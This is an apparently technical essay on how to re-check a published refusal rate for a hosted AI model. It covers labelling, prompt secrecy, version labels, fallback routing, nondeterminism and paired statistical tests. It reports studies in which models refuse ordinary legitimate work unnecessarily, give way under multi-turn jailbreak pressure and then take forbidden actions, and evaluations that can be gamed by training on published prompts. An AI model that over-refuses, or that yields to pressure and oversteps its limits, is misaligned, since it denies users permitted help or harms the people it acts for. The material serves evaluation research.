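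To measure the errors, at least two people should label the same responses independently, using the written definition of a refusal. Baltes and colleagues suggest checking their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff considers data reliable at 0.8 or above, allows only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, and recommends discarding data below 0.667.

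Studies that compare models with human labellers commonly use 100 items. For a refusal rate of 92%, a random 100 would include only about eight responses that weren't refusals, which is too few to say much about the judge's mistakes on them. It is better to draw 100 from the responses that the judge labelled as refusals and another 100 from the rest. Suppose the judge labelled 2,300 of 2,500 responses as refusals. People confirm 99 of the 100 sampled refusals, and decide that 9 of the 100 sampled non-refusals were refusals after all. The corrected rate is

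$$\frac{2300 \times 0.99 + 200 \times 0.09}{2500} = 91.8\%.$$

The second group needs its own human-labelled sample, because the judge may make different mistakes on the June responses. The March sample is still useful, because anyone can test a replacement judge on it if the original becomes unavailable.

### Publishing the prompts or keeping them private

Publishing the prompts lets anybody repeat the test and judge whether the requests were harmful. A large jailbreak study reported success rates of over 80% for two OpenAI models in its "political activities" category. Chouldechova and colleagues read ten published prompts from that category and judged that answering only one of them would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy. They considered seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. If the prompts had been private, outsiders would have had to accept the 80% figure without checking it.

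The drawback of publishing the prompts is that the provider can train on them, either deliberately or because they were included in web text used for training. The model might then refuse 99% of the published requests in June while treating every other harmful request as it did in March. The second group would follow the procedure exactly but would not measure the refusal rate that the claim was about.

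Private prompts reduce this risk, but Baltes and colleagues note that everyone then has to trust whoever holds them. Prompts for a hosted model are also not fully secret, because the evaluator must send every one to the provider. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a provider could work out an evaluator's methods from its request logs. A private set therefore protects the test from developers who gather text from the web, but much less from a provider that wants to pass.

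A compromise is to write one set of prompts and divide it at random. The group publishes one half, along with a hash of the withheld half so that it can later prove it hasn't swapped the prompts. If the refusal rate then rises from 92% to 98% on the published half but stays at 92% on the private half, the likely explanation is training on the published prompts, since a general change in the model should affect both halves. Alseelawi and Aljumaily have planned for a private set of this kind, but theirs is still empty. The group can also put a *canary string* in the published file, a unique marker that a model is unlikely to reproduce unless its developers trained it on the file.

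Publishing the rule for drawing the prompts also lets the second group write new prompts of the same kind and test whether the claim holds for that kind of request in general. The new prompts may happen to be easier or harder than the old ones, so this re-check needs more prompts than one that reuses the originals.

### A record for the 92% claim

The details below are invented. "Top-p" is a setting that excludes the least likely words, and a token is a word or part of a word.

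| Entry | What the first group writes | What nobody can check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and endpoint | example-model-2026-02-10, through the provider's own programming interface | Whether the June requests went to the same service |
| Dates | 3–5 March 2026, with the time of each request | Whether a known update came before or after the test |
| Region and account | United Kingdom; one standard paid account with no special access | Whether a difference comes from the account or region |
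| System prompt | None sent; the provider's own additions are unknown | Whether the tester's instructions caused the refusals |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0, limit of 1,024 tokens, medium reasoning effort, no tools or retrieval | Whether different settings explain a difference |
| Prompts | 500 requests, 50 in each of ten categories, written by a published rule; 250 published, 250 private with a public hash | Whether the requests were harmful, and whether the June requests were comparable |
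| Samples | Five responses per prompt, each in a new conversation | How much of a difference could be due to chance |
| Failed requests | Retried up to twice; all eventually produced a response | Whether technical faults counted as refusals |
| Definition of a refusal | A response that gives none of the harmful help requested, whichever model or filter produced it | Whether both groups counted the same thing |
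| Judge | A named open-weight model, with the hash of its weights, its instructions, temperature 0 and the software version | Whether the judge has changed |
| Human check | Two people labelled 100 responses from each of the judge's two categories; alpha 0.86; corrected rate 91.8% | How often the judge is wrong |
| Combining rule and result | Share of all responses that the judge labelled as refusals: 2,300 of 2,500, or 92.0% | Which of several possible refusal rates the 92% is |
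| Tolerance | 2 percentage points; the results agree if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within 2 points of zero | Whether a later result is close enough |
| Intended use | Customers with standard accounts, until 30 June 2026 or the next announced change, whichever comes first | Whether a June result bears on the claim |
| Saved material | Every request and response, all metadata from the provider and the testing code, with a hash of the whole archive; vetted researchers can obtain the private prompts and harmful responses | Whether another judge would have reached the same figure |

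## What model names and version labels fix

The record for the 92% claim begins with a name, example-model-2026-02-10. How much that name tells the June group depends on what the provider promises about names of its kind. Providers use several kinds of label, and the promises behind them vary widely:

| Label | Example | What the provider promises | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product name | GPT-5, as the name of a product line | That the system belongs to the product line | Everything else, including which model answers |
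| Alias | claude-sonnet-4-5 | To point the name at a current version | The weights, whenever the provider moves the alias |
| Pinned snapshot | claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | To keep the weights fixed | Classifiers, routing, serving software, hardware |
| Backend fingerprint | OpenAI's system_fingerprint | To report which configuration answered | Unknown, because OpenAI hasn't documented exactly what the value covers |
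| Content hash | A hashed version on the host Replicate | To serve the files that produced the hash | Hardware and anything else outside those files |

The provider sends a fingerprint back with the response. Nobody can use it to request a particular system, so at best it can help a checker recognise the one that answered.

Much of the evidence on how providers use these labels comes from the Silent Updates Scorecard, in which Abraham and Bucknall rated what providers disclose about changes to their models. They scored nine developers that run their own endpoints on 29 questions, and seven hosts, such as Amazon Bedrock and Together AI, on four more. One person did all the scoring, using ordinary API access and public documentation, much of it consulted in May 2026. That person linked each score to a quoted passage, and a co-author checked whether the passages supported the scores but didn't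 score the providers independently. Before recording that no provider met a criterion, Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples. The scores describe public documentation, so a low score doesn't mean that a provider keeps poor internal records.

### Product names and aliases

Most people who use a chatbot see only a product name. Seven of the nine developers run both a chatbot and an API, and none of the seven disclosed which dated version its chatbot used. If the first group had measured its 92% in a chatbot, the June group would have had no documented way to choose the matching API model.

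An alias is more specific, but only at a given moment. DeepSeek has kept the alias deepseek-chat available since May 2024, and over nineteen months the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Someone who ran the same script at the beginning and end of that period would have tested two different models. DeepSeek listed the releases in its changelog, so a checker who knows the date of the original test can work out which one it reached. Only two of the nine developers publish a central list of the snapshots their aliases point to. A list from June doesn't show where an alias pointed in March, so the original testers would need to save a copy of the list when they run the test.

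An alias can also resolve to different models for two customers at the same moment. OpenAI gives approved security professionals access to more capable models for cybersecurity work, and its *Cybersecurity checks* warns them that "Alias resolution can change and depends on your approved access." So $r(i;c)$ depends on the account that sends the request as well as on the time.

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a pinned snapshot, because the company stopped putting dates in its model names between those releases. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists gpt-5.2-chat-latest under "model snapshots", although "latest" usually marks a name that moves. A version number doesn't guarantee a fixed model either. In January 2026, the host Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B,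 which is twice the size. Together AI had announced the switch, but Chauvin points out in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that a program already using the old name would have kept running with an entirely different model.

### What a pinned snapshot leaves open

All nine developers in the Scorecard put dates or version numbers in their API names, but only five document a name that users can rely on to stay fixed. A dated name from one of the other four may well be stable, but the developer does not promise it.

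Anthropic makes one of the clearest promises. According to its *Model IDs and versioning* page, it doesn't update "the weights or configuration" of an existing model ID, and releases any new version under a new ID. But the same page lists the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic among the things that can change around the weights. Anthropic evidently uses "configuration" more narrowly than Ristea and Mavroudis, who include all three.

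How useful the promise is therefore depends on the claim. If the claim is about how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy on history questions, fixed weights cover most of what matters. If it is about refusals or jailbreaks, the promise leaves out the classifiers, which may decide the result. Anthropic replaced its biology classifier in August without breaking its promise about model IDs, and it says it has been adjusting the safeguards since it launched Fable 5. The model's name shows whether such classifiers are present, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 has them and Mythos 5 doesn't. But the name doesn't show which version of the classifiers was running on a given day.

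Anthropic describes the effects of infrastructure updates as occasional and "minor", but an 85% drop in biology fallbacks is not minor for someone measuring refusals of biology requests. It also tells developers that such an update is the most likely cause if the model behind a stable ID starts to behave unexpectedly.

### OpenAI's backend fingerprint

For some years OpenAI has offered a more detailed label, the system_fingerprint field, which it describes as identifying the backend configuration that served the request. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether this field could work as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names in batches of 100 identical requests, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed (a number that makes the random choices as repeatable as possible). They sent 116 batches to each name and collected 69,600 responses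 in total.

| Model name requested | Share of the most common fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

These shares limit what a checker can learn from a single recorded fingerprint. If fingerprint $k$ appears in a share $p_k$ of the responses, two responses picked at random have the same fingerprint with probability

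$$\sum_k p_k^2 \le \max_k p_k.$$

For gpt-4o-2024-05-13, which had the fewest fingerprints, two random responses from the same two months would have had different fingerprints at least 81.2% of the time. If the first group had noted one fingerprint in March and the second group a different one in June, they would therefore have learned almost nothing from the difference.

Ristea and Mavroudis report that some fingerprints were in use at the same time and that others replaced earlier ones, but the totals don't show how many fall into each group.

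The survey shows that the field can't serve as a reference, but it doesn't show that the models' behaviour changed. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the value means, so a new one might reflect a new safety filter or a software patch that changes no answers. An unchanged value wouldn't prove much either, since outsiders don't know whether the field covers classifiers. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names, including the dated ones, resolved stably enough. That may be right if stability is read strictly, but counts of fingerprints can't establish that the configurations differed materially.

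The overlaps between names are more useful. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the snapshot it pointed to according to OpenAI's documentation. The snapshots from May and November 2024 shared no fingerprints with any other name. The fingerprint therefore seems to depend on the model version, and someone who collects fingerprints for an alias and its possible targets over the same weeks can make a good guess at which version the alias points to. It would only be a guess, because the alias gpt-4.1 had 67 fingerprints that never appeared under its dated snapshot. Some requests may have gone to another version, or these fingerprints may have been rare and absent from the snapshot's sample by chance.

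This use may not last. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API doesn't include it.

### Content hashes and differences between hosts

Replicate, a company that hosts models for others, offers the strongest label that Abraham and Bucknall found. It identifies each deployed version by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available through its API. An evaluator who records the hash can later request the same version, whereas a user who records a fingerprint can't request the version it identifies. Abraham and Bucknall write that the evaluator can then verify that the two versions are bit-for-bit identical. This still assumes that Replicate runs the files that the hash identifies, because a user who sees only the responses can't recompute the hash. A change of chips could also alter a few responses without changing the hash.

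No other host or developer in the Scorecard has an equivalent, so for most models, a checker who changes hosts can't tell from the name whether the system is the same. The weights may differ in *quantization*, which means storing each number with fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. Together AI publishes the precision it uses for each model, and serves OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. Groq serves the same model without disclosing its precision, and five other hosts don't disclose the precision of the models they serve. Someone who finds different refusal rates on Together AI and Groq therefore can't rule out quantization as the reason.

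Anthropic told users in its Claude 3 documentation that snapshots with the same date were "identical across all platforms". Even if the weights are identical, customers may get different systems, because hosts can add their own filters, as Azure does for OpenAI's models.

Hosts also withdraw the same model at different times. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere stopped serving command-r-03-2024 in September 2025, and Bedrock kept it for another eleven months. Researchers may therefore still be able to re-check a claim after the developer has withdrawn the model, but if they get a different result, they also have to consider whether the host is the cause.

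### From a safety report to the model that answers

The first group can record the name it used, but many of the most widely cited behavioural claims come from developers. Seven of the nine developers in the Scorecard publish numerical results from safety tests, such as refusal rates. To re-check one of these results, an outsider first has to find out which version the developer tested.

OpenAI's report on GPT-5 shows that a model name can fail to identify the version tested, even when a developer publishes a great deal. The forty-page report gives safety scores by category for systems it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but it doesn't specify which dated version, if any, produced them. An auditor therefore can't tell whether querying gpt-5-2025-08-07, which OpenAI offers through its API, would test the right system. In *Feature Request*, researchers on OpenAI's developer forum asked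 for a dated snapshot of gpt-5-main, or at least a fixed version of the alias gpt-5-chat-latest. They wrote that OpenAI could keep its system prompt secret as long as the behaviour didn't change "out from under published results".

Of the nine developers, only Anthropic identified the evaluated model by a fixed name that outsiders could use. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall count this as a partial success because some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Someone testing the public model could therefore get a lower score even if the report were accurate.

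None of the nine developers gave outsiders a way to trace a response back to the evaluation of the system that produced it. The model name in an API response is the provider's assertion, and nothing public confirms that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind it match those in the report. This is unsurprising, since confirming the match would take some form of technical proof. The eight developers that didn't identify the snapshot they had tested have less excuse, because doing so would have taken one line in a report.

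The nine developers' usage policies aren't tied to model versions either. If a report counts responses that violate the policy, readers may have to work out from the report's date which edition applied. Changelogs supply only some of the missing history. Eight developers publish one, but mostly to announce new models and prices, and only two flag changes that affect safety.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reached the same conclusion. None of the seven developers and six hosts it covered documented every link between a published safety evaluation and the system that users reach. The audit required providers to identify the evaluated version, show which version was answering, and explain which changes would lead them to repeat the evaluation or narrow their earlier claims. Its sample presumably overlaps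 with the Scorecard's, so the two results agree but are probably not separate evidence about 29 companies.

The audit also included four small experiments on live systems. The first concerned responses that steer the user towards something safer without refusing, which a judge that checks only for refusals could miss. The second found differences between endpoints that all served DeepSeek V3. The third found that a single deployment behaved differently depending on the language of the request, so a refusal rate measured in English may not apply in French. The fourth repeated fixed prompts over 30 days and found that behaviour changed over that period. These experiments show that behaviour can differ in each of these ways, but they do not identify the causes, because none of the deployments was publicly tied to a particular evaluated version.

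### When another model answers

Even if a name always refers to the same model, a different model may answer the request, because the provider can reroute it. On Anthropic's API, this now depends on a customer setting. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a request that the classifiers decline returns a refusal by default, but customers who turn on the fallbacks setting get a reply from another Claude model.

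The fallback setting can have a large effect on a refusal rate. Suppose someone sends 500 requests to Fable 5. The classifiers decline 400, and the model itself refuses 60 of the other 100, for a refusal rate of 92%. If fallbacks are on and Opus 4.8 answers 100 of the 400 declined requests, the rate is 72%. Both figures are correct under the definition in the first group's record, which counts a refusal whichever model or filter produced it. The record therefore also needs an entry for the fallback setting.

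A customer can let Anthropic choose the fallback model or name up to three. Anthropic changes its recommendations over time and doesn't publish them for each model, so an evaluator who wants others to repeat the test should name the models. In either case, the response identifies the model that answered. However, if a classifier interrupts a streamed answer partway through, the start of the stream names the requested model, and only a later part names the replacement. A script that logs the name at the start will therefore record the wrong model.

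After a fallback model takes over a conversation, Anthropic also sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model for about an hour. It recognises the conversation by a hash of its opening text, so if an evaluator sends the same prompt five times in separate conversations, the last four might go directly to the fallback model. The five responses would then not be independent samples of Fable 5. Turning fallbacks off is safer when measuring one model's own refusals.

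The same script can also behave differently on different hosts. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can switch on Anthropic's fallbacks and records which model produced each response. But UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect ignores the setting on Bedrock, Vertex and Azure, and shows a warning. A team that missed the warning could mistake the effect of the missing fallbacks for a real difference in how readily Claude refuses on each platform.

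When OpenAI's classifiers rerouted suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, the customer's request logs showed the name of the responding model. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI may run extra checks and offer the user a retry on a faster model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but it promises that this feature will not switch models silently. Customers of its specialist cybersecurity models can lose access altogether if their traffic looks suspicious enough. The API then returns an error with the code cyber_policy, and the block can extend to the whole organisation unless the customer has given each user a separate identifier. While the block lasts, the name does not resolve to any model for that customer ($r(i;c) = \bot$). An evaluator should not count these errors as refusals by the model, though a claim about the whole service might reasonably include them.

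### Retirement

A pinned snapshot stays fixed only until the provider withdraws it. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI told developers that it would remove six snapshots from its API on 11 December, including gpt-5-2025-08-07 and o3-2025-04-16. Requests for these names will return errors from then on, according to *The change, and the date that matters*, a guide to the shutdown by the consultancy Private DevOps. The GPT-5 snapshot will have been available for sixteen months. Its successor, gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, has a similar lifespan, as OpenAI lists its shutdown date as 1 April 2027.

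After OpenAI shuts down a model, outsiders can still relabel saved responses, but they can't collect new ones from the same endpoint. Microsoft keeps a separate retirement calendar for OpenAI's models on Azure, so a model may remain available there for a while. OpenAI also says that some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity, which is unlikely to help most academic groups. OpenAI's API can include a shutdown date in its entry for each model. An evaluator who records this date on the day of the test can tell readers how long they have to check the result.

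Retirement also creates a problem for people who have used an alias. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working after its dated snapshot was retired, and which model it would then point to. If OpenAI points the alias at a newer model, scripts that use it will keep producing refusal rates with no sign that the original model is gone. Scripts that use the dated name will stop with an error, so the people running them will know they can no longer check the claim that way.

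## Re-measuring a refusal rate

Suppose example-model-2026-02-10 still answers requests in June, and the second group has the first group's record. Before sending any requests, the second group has to know exactly what the first group counted to get 92%, and how much the figure would vary between two measurements of an unchanged system.

Take $n$ prompts with $m$ responses to each, and let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if response $j$ to prompt $i$ is a refusal and 0 if it isn't. The refusal rate is then

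$$\hat r = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} y_{ij}.$$

In the March record, $n$ is 500 and $m$ is 5. Counting whole prompts or topics instead of single responses can change a refusal rate substantially. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) put 38 topics directly to Llama 4 Maverick, each through three user personas. The model refused in 29.8% of the conversations, but it refused all three personas on only three topics, or 7.9%.

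### Partial answers and safe redirections

Many responses fall between "I can't help with that" and a full answer. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sorted responses to harmful requests into refusals, partial answers (limited information with caveats or warnings) and compliance. Larsen counted responses that steered the user towards something safer as refusals.

Counting partial answers as refusals can change a refusal rate more than switching models does. In Larsen's tests, Google's Gemma 3 12B refused outright 78.5% of the time and gave a partial answer another 14.4% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B refused outright 92.5% of the time and gave a partial answer 6.5% of the time. If partial answers count as refusals, the rates become 92.9% and 99.0%. Someone who compared Gemma's rate including partial answers with Qwen's rate excluding them would see two models at about 93%, although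 Qwen refuses more often under either rule.

Even the meaning of "partial" varies between studies. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) uses it for a response that declines the request but still includes useful details about the forbidden material, and counts it as a safeguard failure. Under the definition in the first group's record, a safe redirection is a refusal, but a partial answer isn't, however many warnings it includes.

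### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused everything would score 100% on the first group's test. A second refusal rate, measured on harmless requests, shows how much of a high score comes from refusing too readily. The two rates need separate prompt sets and need to be reported separately, because a new classifier can raise both at once, and a single rate over a mixed set would not show which kind of request the change affected.

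*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models doing office tasks with software tools took forbidden actions and how often they refused unnecessarily. Claude Opus 4.6 took the forbidden action in 4% of adversarial conversations and refused unnecessarily in 17% of legitimate ones. The figures were 2% and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 58% and 33% for Mistral Large 3. The Mistral result shows that a model can refuse often and still fail to refuse what it should.

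The benchmark also pairs some forbidden tasks with a "safe twin" that differs only in the detail that makes the original unsafe. In one forbidden task, a finance analyst asks the model to send a confidential report to an outsider without approval, while in the safe twin the analyst asks it to send the same report to an authorised colleague. A checker who uses this design can tell whether the model reacts to the lack of approval or only to the word "confidential".

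"Refusal" can also mean declining to answer because the documents supplied to a model are contradictory or incomplete. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of refusal, so its results don't bear on claims about dangerous requests. On the short-answer version, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the cases where it should have declined, but wrongly declined more than 60% of the answerable questions.

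### Refusals that give way later

The March rate describes the first response in a new conversation. A user who has just received a refusal can rephrase the request, claim to have permission or insist. Asif and colleagues had another language model do this, choosing each message based on the previous reply. The conversations averaged 14.7 turns. They then measured the share of initial refusals after which the tested model later took the forbidden action. This share ranged from 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60% for Mistral Large 3, with GPT-4o at 27%.

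The researchers call these results preliminary, and some are inconsistent. They report that Claude Opus 4.6 refused and then took the forbidden action in 6% of adversarial conversations, but that only 4% of all adversarial conversations ended in the forbidden action, whether or not the model refused first. Such errors probably don't explain the large gap between the strongest and weakest models, but they may make the exact percentages wrong.

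Earlier turns in a conversation can also change how a model responds to the next request, even when the user applies no pressure. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), all nine models complied less often with a request when it followed a harmless one that they had answered. The June group therefore has to start a new conversation for every response, as the first group did. To find out whether refusals last, it has to measure a separate rate, with a fixed number of turns and a written rule for the follow-up messages.

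### Why an unchanged system gives different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score $z_k$, and the server turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Imagine that only two openings are possible, one leading to a refusal and the other to an answer, and that the refusal scores 2 points higher. At temperature 1 the model refuses 88% of the time, and at temperature 0.5 it refuses 98% of the time. At temperature 0 the server always takes the token with the highest score, so in theory it should give the same response every time.

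Hosted models don't behave that way in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from an AI company, traces most of the variation to the other requests that the server is handling. Servers process requests in batches, and computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the total. In the post's example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. The order often changes with the batch size, so the same request can produce slightly different scores when the server is busy. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen. Other users' requests affect the scores only by changing the batch size.

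To see how much this changes the output, Thinking Machines sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open-weight Qwen model at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. In a separate speed test, the replacements took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26, so a provider has a reason not to use them. An outsider can't install them on a hosted model.

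A model's wording can change without changing whether it refuses. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, sent the same prompts to three very small open models at temperature 0 in batches of different sizes. The labels assigned by an automatic scorer changed in 0.51% of the safety comparisons. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real, which would put the true rate at about 0.16%, though nobody else checked those readings. Across a group of 15 models, the automatic rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. Batch effects of this size would change the labels of at most a dozen prompts out of 500, and usually two or three.

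### How often the decision flips

Larsen's study, which first appeared in December 2025, measured the effects of temperature and the remaining sources of variation together. It covered four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model received 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, at four temperatures with five random seeds per temperature. Each model gave 20 responses to each request, and a Claude model labelled all 70,080 responses.

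A request "flipped" at a given temperature if its five responses didn't all receive the same label. On average across the four models, 7.8% of requests flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Inconsistent labelling by the judge caused some of the flips at temperature 0. In at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at that temperature, the judge gave different labels to identical responses.

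Larsen also measured how often the label of a single response matched the majority label for the same request. For Llama 3.1 8B, it matched the majority of all 20 responses in 92.5% of cases. At a fixed temperature, with the majority taken from five responses, the match rate was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These percentages slightly overstate the reliability of a single response, because each response is also one of the 5 or 20 that determine the majority.

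Single responses can give a good estimate of a model's overall refusal rate, even though they are a poor guide to individual prompts. Some requests that the model usually refuses will happen to get an answer, and some that it usually answers will happen to get a refusal, but these errors largely cancel in the total. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that a refusal rate from single responses is wrong by 7.5 percentage points.

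How often two responses to the same prompt get different labels is more useful for re-checking a rate. Larsen doesn't report this, but does report that at temperature 1 the most common label covered about 94% of a prompt's five responses on average. This implies that two responses disagree between 8% and 12% of the time. A group that sent the same 500 prompts twice to exactly the same system should expect roughly 40 to 60 of the labels to change. The two refusal rates would typically differ by a percentage point or two.

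Hosted frontier models may be more or less stable than these, and stability also depends on the prompts. Of the 112 requests that Larsen classed as copyright-related, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. A test set of borderline requests will produce a noisier rate than one of obvious crimes, so the June group should estimate the noise from repeated responses to its own prompts.

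### Comparing 460 refusals with 440

Start with the simplest version of the opening case, in which each group sends 500 prompts once. The model refuses 460 in March and 440 in June. If the groups used separate prompts drawn in the same way, the usual test pools the two rates, which gives 0.9, and divides the gap by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{0.92 - 0.88}{\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 \times \left(\frac{1}{500} + \frac{1}{500}\right)}} \approx 2.1.$$

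If the underlying rates were equal, a gap at least this large would arise about 3.5% of the time. Most researchers would call that significant, but only narrowly.

Now suppose that both groups sent the same 500 prompts. The second group can then line up the labels prompt by prompt:

| | Refused in June | Answered in June | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refused in March** | 430 | 30 | 460 |
| **Answered in March** | 10 | 30 | 40 |
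| **Total** | 440 | 60 | 500 |

McNemar's test uses only the 40 prompts whose label changed. If the rate had stayed the same, a changed label would be equally likely to go in either direction, as with a fair coin. Thirty went from refusal to answer and ten went the other way, so

$$z = \frac{30 - 10}{\sqrt{30 + 10}} \approx 3.2,$$

and the chance of so lopsided a split is about 0.2%. The totals are the same as before, but the evidence of a change is much stronger.

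Pairing helps because the model refuses some prompts every time and answers others every time. With separate sets of prompts, one set may by chance contain more of those the model always answers. Using the same prompts both times removes that source of chance. If a prompt's label in March did not help predict its label in June, we would expect the same totals to come with about 55 changes one way and 35 the other. McNemar's $z$ would then be $20/\sqrt{90}$, or 2.1, the same as in the unpaired test.

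The evidence that the system changed is the imbalance between 30 and 10. The total of 40 changed labels would not be suspicious by itself, since two runs on one of Larsen's models could easily produce that many. A checker who reports only that "8% of decisions changed" has therefore not shown that anything happened to the system.

### Several responses to one prompt

The first group actually collected five responses to each prompt, and 2,300 of the 2,500 responses were refusals. If the June group gets 2,200 refusals out of 2,500, the unpaired formula gives a $z$ of 4.7, but it assumes that the 2,500 responses in each group are independent. They aren't, because a model that has refused a request four times will probably refuse it a fifth time. The fifth response therefore adds less information than a response to a new prompt.

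Heverin's data on GPT-4.1 show how strong this clustering can be. Heverin took 66 requests that the model had refused and reworded each in 25 ways. About 5.3% of the rewordings got at least a partial answer. If those answers had been spread at random, 74% of the original requests would have received at least one. Only 32% did, because the answers were concentrated in a minority of requests. Heverin therefore used a regression method that treats all the rewordings of one request as a cluster. Some rewordings asked for a more general or more limited version of the original, so a few of the answers may be reasonable responses to milder requests.

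The standard correction divides the number of responses by the *design effect*, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ measures how alike the labels for a single prompt are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical labels. If the model refuses 92% of the time and two responses to the same prompt disagree 8% of the time, $\rho$ is about 0.46. With five responses per prompt ($m = 5$), the design effect is 2.8, so the 2,500 responses carry as much information about requests of this kind as about 880 independent responses, and $z$ falls from 4.7 to 2.8. Even with unlimited repeats, 500 prompts would carry no more information than about 1,100 independent responses.

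This limit applies to claims about a kind of request. If the claim covers only the 500 listed prompts, the choice of prompts adds no sampling error, and every further response makes the estimated rate more precise. When re-checking the same prompts, the June group can also avoid estimating $\rho$ by calculating each prompt's refusal rate in both months, subtracting one from the other, and applying an ordinary paired test to the 500 differences.

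### Showing that two rates agree

Suppose instead that each group had tested only 100 prompts, drawn separately, and got 92 refusals and 88. The unpaired $z$ would be 0.9, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall in the refusal rate would run from −4 to 12 points. It would be careless to report that the rate had not changed, because the data would be compatible both with no change and with a model that now helps with harmful requests far more often.

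Kadadekar reports null results well. One experiment found no overall effect from varying which other requests shared a batch, and the paper states that the test could have detected only effects of about 4.7 points or more. In another analysis, four groups of models differed by 0.28 points on average, well inside a margin of 3 points. Kadadekar does not call them equivalent, because with only 15 models the estimate was too uncertain.

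An equivalence test, like the ones Facchini ran, starts from the assumption that the rates differ by at least the tolerance $\delta$. It uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a fall of $\delta$ or more and one to rule out an equally large rise. If each uses the 5% level, both pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$, which is the rule in the first group's record.

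The paired results above do not pass with a tolerance of 3 points. The refusal rate fell by 4 points, with a 90% interval from 1.9 to 6.1. A report of this result should say that the rate has very probably fallen, since the interval excludes zero, but that it is unclear whether the fall exceeds the tolerance, since the interval includes values on both sides of 3.

To find out how many prompts an equivalence test needs, let $D$ be the share of prompts whose label changes between the two runs. If the true rates are equal and each group collects one response per prompt, the number of prompts that gives an 80% chance of passing is

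$$n = \frac{D\,(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test, and the 1.282 from splitting the 20% risk of failure between the two sides. The same formula works for separate sets of prompts with $D = 2p(1-p)$, which is 0.147 when the refusal rate $p$ is 92%.

| Design | Tolerance | True difference | Prompts needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | 3 points | None | 1,401 |
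| Same prompts, 12% of labels change | 3 points | None | 1,142 |
| Same prompts, 8% of labels change | 3 points | None | 762 |
| Same prompts, 8% of labels change | 3 points | 1 point | 1,235 |
| Same prompts, 8% of labels change | 2 points | None | 1,713 |

One response to each of 500 prompts is not enough to confirm agreement within 3 points, even on a system that hasn't changed. When the claim concerns the listed prompts, collecting several responses to each can make up the shortfall. With five responses per prompt, the first group's design has about a 94% chance of confirming agreement within its tolerance of 2 points, if two responses to the same prompt disagree 8% of the time. A true change of one point would make confirmation much harder, so a group that expects small harmless drifts should plan for a larger sample or accept a wider tolerance.

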